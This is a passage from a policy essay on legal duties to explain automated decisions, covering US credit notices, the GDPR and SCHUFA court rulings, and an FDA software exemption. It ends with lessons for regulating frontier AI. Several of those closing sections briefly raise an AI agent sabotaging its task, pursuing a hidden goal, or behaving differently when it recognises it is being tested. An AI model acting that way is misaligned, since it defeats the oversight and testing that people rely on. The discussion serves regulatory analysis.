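The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. They had only interpreted existing law, so lenders still have to give specific reasons. The bureau then amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes, none of which concerns the notice. The most important ends liability for *disparate impact*, where a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without good justification. Rouzer's *Trump Administration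 Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that two organisations, including the National Urban League, challenged the amendments in court in October.

Banks also answer to examiners for the quality of their models. From 2011 the main guidance was a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7, on how banks should develop, validate and monitor models. The three federal banking agencies replaced it in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions "interpretability measures" and comparison with other models as ways to check whether a model's design is sound. It sets no enforceable standards, and examiners won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and doesn't cover generative or agentic AI.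 The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models at the same time, according to its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026).

The OCC (2026) now has a separate framework to help examiners review generative and agentic AI, including in credit decisions. The OCC suggests ranking systems by the possible consequences of failure, their autonomy and the amount of human oversight, "rather than the technical sophistication" of the technology. A simple program that can move money might therefore get closer scrutiny than an advanced model that drafts internal memos. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the framework doesn't address AI models that refuse creditworthy applicants without a clear reason. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI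 guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models.

Some states are adding their own duties. From 1 January 2027, a Colorado law will require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). This could help an applicant whose file contains somebody else's unpaid bill, but it would help much less if the data were correct and the model had misjudged the applicant.

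The duty to explain has stayed the same, but federal agencies first tightened and then loosened their guidance on how to meet it. A study of how the duty affected lenders' models has to account for these changes, because a bank chooses a model based on what it expects examiners to accept as well as on what the statute says.

### When a complex model is worth allowing

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) examines whether regulators would do better to make lenders use simple models or to allow complex ones and check them through explanations. It treats this as a principal-agent problem, in which a regulator (the principal) relies on a lender (the agent) whose goals differ from the regulator's.

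The regulator can't understand the lender's whole model, so she chooses between two policies. Under the first, the lender may use only a simple formula with a few variables, which the regulator can control completely. Under the second, the lender may build any model, but the regulator sees a short summary of how its scores vary with a few variables and decides what that summary must look like. The lender then picks the most accurate model whose summary meets her requirements.

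An example with invented numbers shows how much the summary matters. It uses two facts about each applicant: whether they have defaulted before, and whether they have a home-equity line, which lets them borrow against their house. In good times, applicants with a home-equity line are more likely to repay, so the lender counts it in their favour. The regulator worries about a downturn, when they are less likely to repay, and wants it to count against them. The four kinds of applicant are equally common, and each applicant's score is their predicted chance of repayment.

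| Applicant | Lender's model | Regulator's ideal | Simple model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No default, has a line | 97 | 91 | 90 |
| No default, no line | 83 | 89 | 90 |
| Past default, has a line | 69 | 63 | 70 |
| Past default, no line | 71 | 77 | 70 |
| **Average squared distance from regulator's ideal** | **36** | **0** | **25** |

The simple model uses only past default, and the regulator prefers it to the lender's unregulated model.

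Now she allows the complex model but asks for a summary. A general-purpose explanation would focus on past default, since that explains most of the variation in the scores. People without a default average 90 in both the lender's model and her ideal, and people with one average 70 in both. The lender passes her check without changing anything, and the distance is still 36.

If she instead asks about the home-equity line, she sees that people with one score 83 on average and people without one score 77. She wants those averages reversed. The lender can comply by subtracting 6 points from everyone with a line and adding 6 to everyone without one, which happens to produce exactly her ideal scores.

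Blattner and colleagues derive a general condition from this reasoning. Let *L* be the lender's preferred score and *R* the regulator's. If the regulator uses the best available summary, she should allow complex models when

*unexplained part of (L − R) < unexplained part of R*

Each side is the average squared error that remains after the best fit with a few variables. In the example, the home-equity line explains the whole disagreement, so the left side is 0, while the best simple model leaves an error of 25 on the right. Complex models are worth allowing if the disagreement between lender and regulator is easier to describe than the right answer is. A simple model is safer if the disagreement is large and too complicated to describe with a few variables.

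This supports part of the case for regulating results instead of design, but the regulator's job is hard. She has to know what she is worried about and have a good enough idea of the right answer to set the terms of the summary.

### The test on credit-card data

Blattner and colleagues applied the model to about 300,000 US credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They trained models on 80 per cent of the files and tested them on the rest. The complex model used boosted trees, a large set of small decision trees that correct one another's errors, and drew on 518 variables to predict whether a person would default within two years. The simple model was a linear regression with five variables, and each explanation also used five.

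In the main test, the regulator wanted smaller differences between minority and majority applicants. The models didn't use race or ethnicity. The researchers inferred both from names and addresses to measure the gap, and they assumed the lender would approve anyone with a predicted repayment chance of at least 85 per cent.

| Model | Gap in approval rates, percentage points | Increase in prediction error |
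|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.5 | – |
| Complex, general explanation | 0.9 | 10% |
| Complex, targeted explanation | Near zero | 10% |
| Simple, lender's choice | 1.8 | 18% |
| Simple, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 22% |

The targeted explanation used variables that best distinguished minority from majority applicants, such as average credit-card limits, instead of those that best summarised the scores. It nearly eliminated the gap with about the same loss of accuracy as the general explanation.

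The paper's introduction understates how much the simple models reduced the gap. It gives the reduction as only 1.0 point, but in the detailed results 1.0 point is the gap that remains under the regulator's preferred simple model. That model therefore removed about three-quarters of the original gap, and even the simple model the lender would have chosen removed more than half. The simple models mainly lost accuracy.

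A second test shows what that loss means for lending when the regulator cares about performance in a downturn. It used another 50,000 people whose card applications had recently failed, and assumed that all of them would repay in good times and default in bad ones. In good times, the lender's simple model approved 63 per cent of the people who later defaulted, compared with 53 per cent for the unconstrained complex model and 56 per cent for the complex model with a targeted explanation. All three approved 88 to 90 per cent of those who repaid. In the downturn, the complex model with a targeted explanation also approved fewer defaulters than the simple one.

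The result was less clear when judged by prediction error. In good times, the targeted explanation made the lender too pessimistic, which left the complex model with a larger error than the lender's simple model (0.125 against 0.104). Blattner and colleagues conclude that both sides do better with a properly regulated complex model. Their data support this for the fairness test, but in the downturn test, whether both sides do better depends on whether the lender cares about its approvals or about the accuracy of every score.

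A larger problem with using these results to judge inspectable models is that the study limited its simple model to five of 518 variables, which is very strict. A scorecard with 20 factors, or an additive model, would still be readable and might recover much of the lost accuracy. The study shows that severely limiting complexity has greater drawbacks than using a well-aimed explanation, but it doesn't compare that explanation with the best readable model.

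The explanation in the study is also for a regulator, who uses it to change the lender's model before anyone applies. An applicant couldn't use it to find out why she was refused. It is also useful only if the regulator has a goal, and the CFPB has much less reason to ask for the explanation that worked best now that it has removed disparate impact from Regulation B.

### A readable model in an explanation contest

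A 2018 contest tested Rudin's claim about readable models more directly. FICO, the company behind the best-known US credit score, ran it with several universities, using data on about 10,000 people who had applied for home-equity lines of credit. Teams had 23 features for each applicant and had to predict who would fall seriously behind on payments within two years. The organisers expected teams to build an opaque model and then explain it.

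*Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019), by Rudin and Joanna Radin, recounts how Rudin's team at Duke University found that an opaque model was unnecessary for the data. The team sorted the features into ten groups, such as missed payments, and built a small readable model for each. Each model produced a risk score, and a final formula combined the ten scores. A loan officer could see which group had raised an applicant's risk and then look inside that group for the cause. The combined model was about as accurate as the opaque ones the team tried. A team from IBM Research won the contest for its explanations, while FICO gave the Duke team a separate award for its transparent model.

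The contest is consistent with the results of Blattner and colleagues. Its 23 features already summarized people's credit histories, so experts had done much of the work that a complex model might otherwise do. With 518 variables and over 200,000 borrowers to learn from, boosted trees have far more chance to find useful combinations. Together, the results suggest that a readable model loses little accuracy when people have prepared the data well and the model can use all of it, but loses more when a rule limits it to a handful of variables.

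Lenders also have a middle option between a scorecard and an unrestricted network. Since 2018, Equifax, one of the three big US credit bureaus, has marketed a neural network designed to produce reason codes. Its designers constrain the network so that each factor can push the score in only one direction. For example, more missed payments can never improve the score.

Without the constraint, a network may learn odd local patterns that make explanations unreliable. For example, if most of the few people in its data with exactly three missed payments happened to repay, a third missed payment might raise the score. A notice that cited an applicant's two missed payments as a problem would then not be reliably true of the model. With the constraint, the lender can reset one factor at a time to its best value and record the gain. If the applicant's score rises from 610 to 650 with a perfect payment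 record and to 625 with low card balances, her payment record is the main reason her score isn't higher, and improving it can never lower her score.

The network still combines factors in ways that are hard to follow, so it is only partly inspectable, and the constraint would miss any real pattern in which a factor's effect changes direction. But the network shows that a duty to explain can influence design without banning a technology. New and Castro called such a duty a mandate to use less effective AI, but in credit it also encouraged developers to build neural networks that could meet it.

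### What one readable sentence costs

In marketing, a firm can measure how much money it loses by using a readable rule. Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, used an experiment in which a durable-goods retailer mailed a $10 discount to randomly chosen households in December 2003. The data covered 176,961 households. Because the retailer chose the recipients at random, Zhang could estimate the profit from any rule for deciding who gets the discount.

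He required the rule to fit into one sentence with three conditions, which a shop assistant could read out to a customer. The best such rule targeted people who had spent heavily at Christmas but not in spring, or who had spent relatively little during the previous year's holiday promotion. It made 23 cents less profit per customer than the best opaque model, a reduction of 7.5 per cent. Mailing everyone would have made another 38 cents less. Targeting with the opaque model therefore added 61 cents per customer over mailing everyone, and the one-sentence rule kept 38 cents of that gain, or just over 60 per cent.

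Zhang also found that firms do better to learn a readable rule directly from the data than to build an opaque model first and simplify it. This supports Rudin's design advice. It also means that researchers who get their readable models by simplifying opaque ones will overestimate how much is lost by using inspectable models.

The 7.5 per cent figure is a poor estimate for lending because it comes from a single promotion, and no US credit law requires a lender to put its entire model into one sentence. Zhang's calculation of how firms might respond is more widely useful. With 10 million customers, the readable rule would cost a firm $2.3 million a month. If the penalty for not explaining were $20 million and regulators caught one offender in ten, the expected penalty would be $2 million. A firm that cared only about profit might then keep its opaque model, even though switching to the readable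 one would cost less than a tenth of its profit.

### Whether machine learning moved to other lenders

The duty to explain applies to almost every firm that lends to Americans, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers nonbank lenders as well as banks. Upstart, an online lending platform that scores applicants with machine learning and works largely through partner banks, can't avoid the required notices by being a technology company. If the duty had displaced machine learning, one would expect to find more of it at lenders that the duty doesn't cover, but there are almost no such lenders to compare.

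Supervision differs much more. Examiners visit banks regularly and, until this year, expected them to follow SR 11-7, while many nonbank lenders have never faced a comparable review of their models. Bankers have complained mainly about this supervision. *Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models*, a Risk.net article, describes worries that the agencies' request for information about machine learning might lead to new rules that stifle credit models that are hard to explain. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (CBA, 2025), a trade group, told the White House's science office that agencies were applying their guidance on models and outside suppliers inconsistently, and that the lack of clarity was a barrier. It supported applying the principles behind the guidance to AI. Both sources show what banks feared or wanted, which is weaker evidence than a record of models they abandoned.

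Lending has moved from banks to nonbanks. In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (2018), Buchak, Matvos and colleagues found that nonbanks nearly doubled their share of new US mortgages between 2007 and 2015. They used a model to attribute about 60 per cent of that growth to regulation and about 30 per cent to technology. The regulatory burdens they examined included capital requirements, mortgage lawsuits and a change of supervisor. The duty to explain refusals wasn't among them, and couldn't easily have been, because it applied to nonbanks too.

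This is good evidence that displacement can be large when a rule applies to some lenders but not their competitors. It provides little evidence about explanation duties. A careless reader of these figures could blame the notices for a shift that had other causes.

FinRegLab's 2021 market survey, *The Use of Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting*, described both banks and nonbanks using machine learning to decide on loans, especially credit cards and unsecured personal loans. Card issuers have millions of accounts to learn from and see the results quickly, which may explain where lenders adopted machine learning better than the notice rules do.

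Displacement could also happen inside a bank, which might keep a readable model for approvals and use opaque ones where it doesn't have to give anyone a reason, such as detecting fraud or choosing whom to send an offer. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the most common uses of AI among UK financial firms were improving internal processes, cybersecurity and fraud detection. The US notice duty doesn't apply to lending in Britain, so it can't fully explain this pattern. Fraud also changes quickly, and a bank has only a moment to stop a payment, which would make machine learning attractive with or without an explanation rule.

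The changes of 2026 may provide a better test of whether model supervision was holding banks back. If it was, banks' use of complex credit models should now grow faster than nonbanks', since the new guidance is not enforceable and the notice duty is the same for both. But banks are still supervised. Sexton (2026), in *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting*, reported in June that examiners were asking banks hard questions about AI, and that lawyers expected mortgage brokers to face the same. If brokers do, the gap between supervised and less supervised lenders may narrow because brokers face more scrutiny.

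### What carries over to frontier AI

In credit, the duty to explain seems to have done less damage than critics of mandates would predict. Lenders can meet it with a wide range of models, the best readable ones lose little accuracy on well-prepared data, and nearly every competitor has to comply. Its main weakness is that lenders can comply formally without helping applicants, since a true reason code can still leave an applicant with little idea of what to do next. The CFPB also thought it necessary to tell lenders not to tick inaccurate reasons on its form.

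The lesson from credit scoring that transfers best concerns whom the rule covers. The notice duty applies to anyone who lends to Americans, wherever the model came from, and it has not obviously driven lenders away. A frontier AI rule that applied to every model sold or used in a country would have similar coverage, whereas a rule that applied only to developers based there would resemble the bank regulations that helped nonbanks grow. Even the broader rule would have a gap that rarely arises in credit law, because a model can do harm inside the developer's laboratory before it is sold.

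The constrained networks are also encouraging because they keep much of a neural network's flexibility while making the reasons given for its decisions more reliable. Developers had a commercial motive to build them because lenders needed the notices, and a frontier rule might create demand for monitorable designs in the same way. But a credit model has a few hundred named inputs, and designers know which way inputs such as missed payments should move the score. No one can specify such directions for the internal numbers of a model that writes software.

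Targeted explanations would be even harder to transfer. They worked in the lending study because the regulator knew which disagreement to look for and could check the result against the repayment records of 60,000 people. With a frontier model, the regulator might want to prevent sabotage without knowing which features of the model would reveal it. In Blattner and colleagues' terms, the disagreement between developer and regulator might be as hard to describe as the right behaviour. Their condition favours simple models in that case, but no simple alternative exists at the frontier.

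## The GDPR: predictions, avoidance and court rulings

US lenders have long known they must give reasons for refusing credit, but in Europe people argued for years over whether a similar duty existed. The GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, covers automated decisions about loans, jobs, insurance and much else. It is a useful test of the case against mandates because critics made definite predictions beforehand and the EU's highest court later made the duty stricter.

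### What the regulation requires

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, such as refusing them a loan. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

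Articles 13 to 15 require organisations that make such decisions to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decisions' significance and likely consequences. The organisation must provide this without being asked, usually when it collects the data (Articles 13 and 14), and a person can also request it at any time (Article 15).

The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation of a particular decision only in Recital 71, which is part of its preamble. Courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles, but a recital can't create a duty by itself.

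None of these provisions names a type of model. They also apply to foreign companies that handle the data of people in the EU, so a lender can't avoid them by moving its servers abroad. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of global revenue, whichever is greater.

### Does the GDPR create a right to explanation?

Goodman and Flaxman (2016), two Oxford researchers, started the debate with *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*. They argued that the GDPR would "effectively create" such a right. They thought an explanation should at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, for example whether belonging to a minority makes an applicant less likely to get a loan.

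In their simulation, every borrower had a 95 per cent chance of repaying, whatever their race. A cautious lender approved people only if it was statistically confident that their chance was above 90 per cent. With 500 people in the data, the lender refused all non-white applicants when they made up less than 30 per cent of the population, because it had too few examples of them to be confident. If it told a refused applicant only that her score was too low, she might wrongly conclude that she was a bad risk.

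Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining why it reached a particular decision. A lender does the first if it tells all applicants that it considers income and payment history, and the second if it tells one applicant that two missed payments sank her application. They argued that the GDPR requires only the first, for three main reasons:

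1. The European Parliament had proposed a binding right to an explanation of individual decisions. The negotiators left it out of the articles and put it in the preamble, apparently on purpose.
2. Articles 13 and 14 apply before there is any decision to explain. Article 15 can apply afterwards, but it uses the same wording, including the forward-looking phrase "envisaged consequences".
3. An EU directive from 1995 already contained a similar right of access. Most countries had interpreted it as a right to general information, which companies could limit further by citing trade secrets.

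Wachter and colleagues called what remained a "right to be informed" and warned that the GDPR could turn out to be "toothless".

In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), Selbst and Powles objected that neither side had paid enough attention to the word "meaningful". They argued that the information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, and proposed judging it by what she can do with it. For example, she should understand a decision well enough to exercise any right to contest it, or to tell whether she has a discrimination claim. They opposed fixed rules about the form of an explanation, because a duty to list the main factors might exclude a neural network that a firm could explain in another way. But they accepted that if a technology could not meet the law's requirements, firms would have to stop using it.

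Wachter and Mittelstadt also worked with Chris Russell on a method that could satisfy much of this demand. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed telling people what change would have led to a different result. For example, a lender could say, "We refused you at an income of €30,000, but would have approved you at €34,000." The lender can find that figure by changing the application until the model's decision changes, without understanding how the model works inside.

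### What critics predicted, and what happened

Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Washington, predicted on Twitter in January 2018 that the GDPR would outlaw deep learning. Wachter and colleagues cite earlier commentary, including a *Forbes* article with a headline about whether the rules meant "killing machine learning".

That did not happen. The EU's highest court has since ruled twice on these provisions without banning any type of model. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, has listed gradient tree boosting, the kind of complex model that Blattner and colleagues tested, among its scoring methods. Most uses of deep learning, such as translation, don't involve a decision that Article 22 covers.

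Goodman and Flaxman were more careful. They thought Article 22 could prohibit many algorithms then used for credit, insurance, advertising and social networks, and might require "a complete overhaul of standard and widely used algorithmic techniques". Advertising and social networks kept using machine learning, but German credit scoring underwent something like an overhaul about a decade after their paper.

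Critics also expected European AI to fall behind. The Center for Data Innovation, which published New and Castro's report, warned in 2018 that the GDPR would put European firms at a disadvantage against rivals in North America and Asia. Most leading AI developers today are American or Chinese, but Europe already had fewer large technology companies and less venture capital before 2018, and the GDPR's explanation duty probably didn't cause the gap. That duty applies equally to American and German companies that assess German borrowers, and training a language model isn't a decision about a person under Article 22.

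The GDPR as a whole did have substantial economic effects. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and concluded that the regulation caused about a third of them to leave and that the number of new apps fell by half. Jia, Jin and Wagman found that venture investment in EU technology companies fell relative to investment in American ones after the GDPR took effect.

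These studies are evidence about privacy regulation, and neither isolates the effect of the duty to explain. The GDPR also requires a legal basis for collecting data, limits how long firms can keep it and gives people the right to have it deleted. A torch app that collected users' locations had no loan decisions to explain, but it might have closed because of these other rules.

The same confusion could arise in credit scoring. In April 2025 an appeal court in Cologne ruled that credit bureaus must delete a record of an unpaid debt as soon as the person settles it, although other German courts disagreed. In its 2025 lobbying paper *BDSG-Novelle unter den Maßgaben des Koalitionsvertrages umsetzen*, the credit bureau SCHUFA objects that people who settled such a debt within the past three years are ten times as likely to default as people with no such record. If SCHUFA is right, earlier deletion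 makes scores less accurate. A researcher who treated the GDPR as a single rule might attribute that loss of accuracy to its explanation requirements, even though it would also occur with a perfectly readable model.

### Two ways to stay outside Article 22

New and Castro predicted that companies would use people to get around the rules. Article 22 covers only decisions made *solely* by automated means, so Wachter and colleagues warned that companies might avoid it with even trivial human involvement.

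European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in their 2017 draft guidance. As Selbst and Powles report, the guidance required human oversight to be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture". The person reviewing a decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the available data.

Outsiders can't easily check whether a bank meets this standard. Suppose an employee reviews 240 automated recommendations in an eight-hour day, spending two minutes on each, and changes one a day. She may have full authority to overrule the model but too little time to find its mistakes, or the model may be right so often that even a careful reviewer would rarely change anything. To tell which, a regulator would need to know what she looked at and how she performed on cases where the model was wrong.

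The other way to stay out of scope was to divide the decision between two firms. Blasek's conference presentation *Umbruch in der Score-Welt* (2025) describes how this worked in Germany. SCHUFA sent a score to a bank, which refused the applicant. When she asked about the score, the bank couldn't explain it because SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA replied that it had made no decision, so it didn't owe her meaningful information about the logic behind the score.

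She could still learn that SCHUFA used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and that her general score was, for example, 99.62 per cent. But she couldn't find out which facts about her had affected her score or by how much. SCHUFA had six industry scores based on more than 250 criteria, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice had ruled in 2014, under the previous law, that the formula and weights were trade secrets.

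SCHUFA and the banks already had this arrangement, so they didn't need to invent it to avoid the GDPR. No work moved to another firm or country. The consumer federation vzbv later proposed in *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring* that credit bureaus be people's main point of contact for problems with their scores, which would at least stop firms from sending applicants back and forth.

### The court closes the gap between bank and bureau

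The case that changed this began when a bank refused an applicant a loan because of a SCHUFA score. The applicant asked SCHUFA to provide information about its scoring logic and to erase data, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. An administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

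The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a credit bureau's score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a bank draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, neither the bureau nor the bank would have to give the applicant the information she needs to defend her rights. When the score counts as a decision, the bureau must give her meaningful information about the logic behind it, and the scoring must fall under one of the exceptions in Article 22. The court also doubted that Germany's existing law on scoring could provide a valid exception.

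The ruling also made token human approval less useful. Previously, a bank could argue that its employee had made the decision. Now, if she almost always refuses people with low scores, the score may count as the decision even if she formally approves each refusal. But if she really weighs the score against the applicant's income, savings and account history, the score may not be decisive, and the bureau could again fall outside Article 22.

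Few lenders seem to have changed how they use scores. In heise online's *NextGen Scoring*, SCHUFA's chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, said demand for scores had not fallen and "a few" customers had changed their processes. She also said a score shouldn't automatically rule someone out. Lenders may already have been considering other information, or they may have kept relying on the score alone. A refused applicant can't easily tell which, so she may not know whether the ruling helps her.

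### What counts as an explanation

The Court of Justice addressed what explanations must contain in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a credit risk using an automated check.

According to the court, a firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It doesn't have to disclose its algorithm or explain it in detail. The court suggested that it might be enough to show how far different data would have changed the result. A firm can't cite trade secrets to refuse all information. If it claims secrecy, it must show the disputed material to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the competing interests.

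The court's position is close to that of Selbst and Powles, since the explanation has to help the person exercise her rights. The Swiss banking-law site cdbf.ch points out that the method the court suggested resembles the counterfactual one. With this method, a lender can keep an opaque model and still give a truthful explanation.

But such an explanation leaves the firm a lot of choice. Suppose an applicant scores 570 and needs 600. Paying off one loan would raise her score to 604, and so would keeping her current account open for three more years. The firm could truthfully tell her either one, though only the first is something she can do now. Neither shows her how the model would treat someone else, or whether it has learned a bad rule.

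A court in Bayreuth went further in April 2025. According to the editors' summary of the ruling in Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's legal database, a credit bureau must explain which data affected a score, in what way and with what weight. General information about the calculation isn't enough, and trade secrets are no defence. A bureau that uses a scorecard can list the points for each factor, but with boosted trees a factor's weight can differ from person to person, so the bureau would have to estimate it. If more courts follow Bayreuth, bureaus will have a stronger reason to choose readable models than the EU ruling alone gives them.

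In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening other parts of the rules by amending Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The new wording would list the cases in which firms may make solely automated decisions. It would also make clear that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. People would keep the right to human intervention and to contest the decision. Firms would have less reason to add a token reviewer, because they could more easily justify full automation. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must both agree to the change.

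### From 250 criteria to 12

On 17 March 2026 SCHUFA, which holds data on about 68 million people, introduced a score that those people can calculate themselves. The score uses 12 criteria instead of about 250, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, an alert from PwC's German law firm. SCHUFA awards points for each criterion and adds them up to a total between 100 and 999.

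For example, someone who has never defaulted on a debt gets 264 points for payment history. Someone who has just settled a default gets 100, which rises to 135 after one year and 152 after two. That person can see that the default removed 164 points and that waiting two years will restore 52. SCHUFA doesn't calculate a score while a default is unsettled.

To get this far, SCHUFA had to simplify both its model and its presentation of the results. André Muhle, its head of decision strategies, told heise online that a credit card application had previously affected six factors, which also influenced one another. SCHUFA aimed to reduce that to two or three in the new score and to remove interactions as far as possible. It favoured factors for which the risk only rises or only falls as the factor increases, similar to the constraint in Equifax's neural network. Birkholz ruled out complex AI models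 because they would make the score harder to explain.

SCHUFA doesn't say that the court rulings caused it to change its score. It attributes the new score to changes in consumer behaviour since 2016, such as more small loans, and to people's wish for control over their data. It dates its transparency programme to 2022, before either EU ruling, and Blasek reports that a government advisory council's 2018 recommendations inspired it. Around the time of the first ruling, Aussiedlerbote's *Schufa* quoted Birkholz as saying that "how we score is not affected".

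Huertas thinks the rulings made the old approach untenable. The dates are compatible with this view. The Wiesbaden court had already sent its questions to Luxembourg in 2021, so SCHUFA began its reform while waiting for a judgment that might go against it. The rulings can't have started the reform, but the prospect of losing probably encouraged it, and the losses would have made it hard to abandon. Political criticism and an ageing model also gave SCHUFA reasons to act.

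SCHUFA says that its new score predicts defaults about as well as the old one, and, according to Huertas, tests by its corporate customers confirm this. Those customers have a strong interest in accurate scores, but the claim comes from the company that sells the scores. SCHUFA also reports that 83 per cent of people stay in the same score class, 9 per cent move up and 8 per cent move down. These figures show how closely the two scores agree, not which one predicts better.

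The new score could be as accurate as the old one and still be less accurate than it would have been without simplification. Muhle said that newer data alone would have improved the score significantly, but that dropping factors that were hard to explain cancelled out the gain. As an invented example, suppose a score's accuracy is the share of cases in which it correctly ranks a borrower who repaid above one who defaulted. If the old score ranked 75 per cent of these pairs correctly, newer data raised that to 79 and simplification brought it back to 75, making the score inspectable would have lowered its accuracy by 4 percentage points. SCHUFA could still truthfully say that accuracy hadn't fallen. Measuring the loss therefore requires comparing the new score with the best model SCHUFA could have built from the same data.

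Lenders might try to recover the lost accuracy themselves. Huertas advises them to consider whether they need extra data or internal models. Some of the complexity could then move from the credit bureau to the lender, and Article 22 would still apply if the lender made the decision automatically.

SCHUFA says in *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* that only about 25 per cent of the companies that used its industry scores had switched to the new score, including 8 of its 100 largest customers. It expected about half of all customers, and 25 of the largest 100, to be using the new score by the end of 2026. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval to switch, so the old scores will remain available until the end of 2028. Until then, a person's bank may use a different score from the readable one she can check on SCHUFA's website.

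SCHUFA also still sells the old scores, although it originally planned to bring their replacement to market by the end of 2024. It later postponed the consumer launch because too few companies had switched to the new score, according to a *Handelsblatt* article republished by BIIA (2025), a trade body for the business information industry.

### What readers of the new score complain about

vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) describes complaints that German consumer advice centres received between March and May. The centres picked out especially striking cases, so these can't show how common the problems are. One man had more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts, but scored only 695. Another person asked what a flat had to do with their finances. Others had asked SCHUFA specific questions and received only general replies.

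A 22-year-old objected to losing points for having short contract and address histories. According to Biallo (2026), SCHUFA says that age isn't a criterion, but young people can't have had a credit card for 15 years. Blasek questions why a person who opens three accounts or cards within 28 days appears to get 82 points for that criterion, while someone who opens them over three months gets none. SCHUFA can answer that its statistics support the difference, but Blasek wonders whether this merely replaces one black box with another.

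People can therefore follow the calculation and still not know why a factor deserves its points. That is a limit of inspectable models, but the complaints also show why such models are useful. Blasek could hardly have spotted the odd treatment of new accounts when the score depended on 250 secret criteria. A regulator can now ask SCHUFA for the evidence behind that rule.

From November 2026, regulators can also apply Section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which sets more specific requirements for transparency and for the data that scores may use. vzbv has asked whether the section will reliably cover every external credit score. If it doesn't, lenders could buy a less transparent score from a bureau outside its scope.

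### From credit bureaus to AI agents

The SCHUFA ruling came more than five years after the GDPR took effect, and the last lenders won't have to give up the old scores until more than ten years after it did. A frontier developer can release several generations of models in that time. If lawmakers required "meaningful" inspectability and left courts to define it, the courts might not do so until long after the models in question had gone out of use. A frontier rule would need either a definition that inspectors could apply from the start or a regulator that could update the definition quickly.

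The division of responsibility between SCHUFA and the banks could easily recur with AI agents. One company trains a model, another builds an agent with it, and a customer's employee approves the agent's actions. After a serious failure, each could say that someone else had made the decision. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice asked what had determined the outcome in practice. A rule for frontier AI could use the same test, so that no one would be exempt just because an employee approves 240 actions a day without time to check them.

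Counterfactual explanations are good enough for a refused phone customer, but they would be less useful for investigating agents. If an agent deletes a company's database, investigators can vary its instructions until it no longer does. They may learn what triggered the deletion, but not whether the agent was pursuing a hidden goal, which is the most important question. The agent may also behave differently if it recognises that they are testing it.

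The GDPR's history shows that a duty to explain need not outlaw neural networks, because courts can interpret it in ways that opaque models can meet. An architecture rule would leave courts much less room for such an interpretation. SCHUFA could also fall back on a readable model, with a loss of accuracy that lenders seem able to tolerate, but a frontier developer has no readable model to fall back on.

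## Medical devices: an exemption for reviewable software and trials of explanations

Credit law and the GDPR penalise firms that fail to explain a decision. US medical law instead exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device if the doctor can check the basis of its advice. Researchers have run experiments to test the assumption behind this exemption, that people who can see how a model works will catch its mistakes.

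### Four criteria, one of them about inspection

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software intended to diagnose or treat disease. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some *clinical decision support* software, which advises health professionals about their patients, from the legal definition of a device. In Health Data Management's *21st Century Cures Act clarifies FDA regulation of software*, the industry lawyer Bradley Merrill Thompson calls the reasoning behind this exemption common sense, because a doctor who can double-check a recommendation needs the FDA's protection less.

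To qualify, software must meet all four criteria that Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, set out for developers.

| Criterion | What the software must do | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoid analysing medical images, signals from test instruments or patterns such as heart traces | Software that measures a suspected nodule on a scan |
| 2 | Work from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines | Software that bases a diagnosis on unverified sources |
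| 3 | Advise a health professional without directing her judgement | An insulin calculator for patients |
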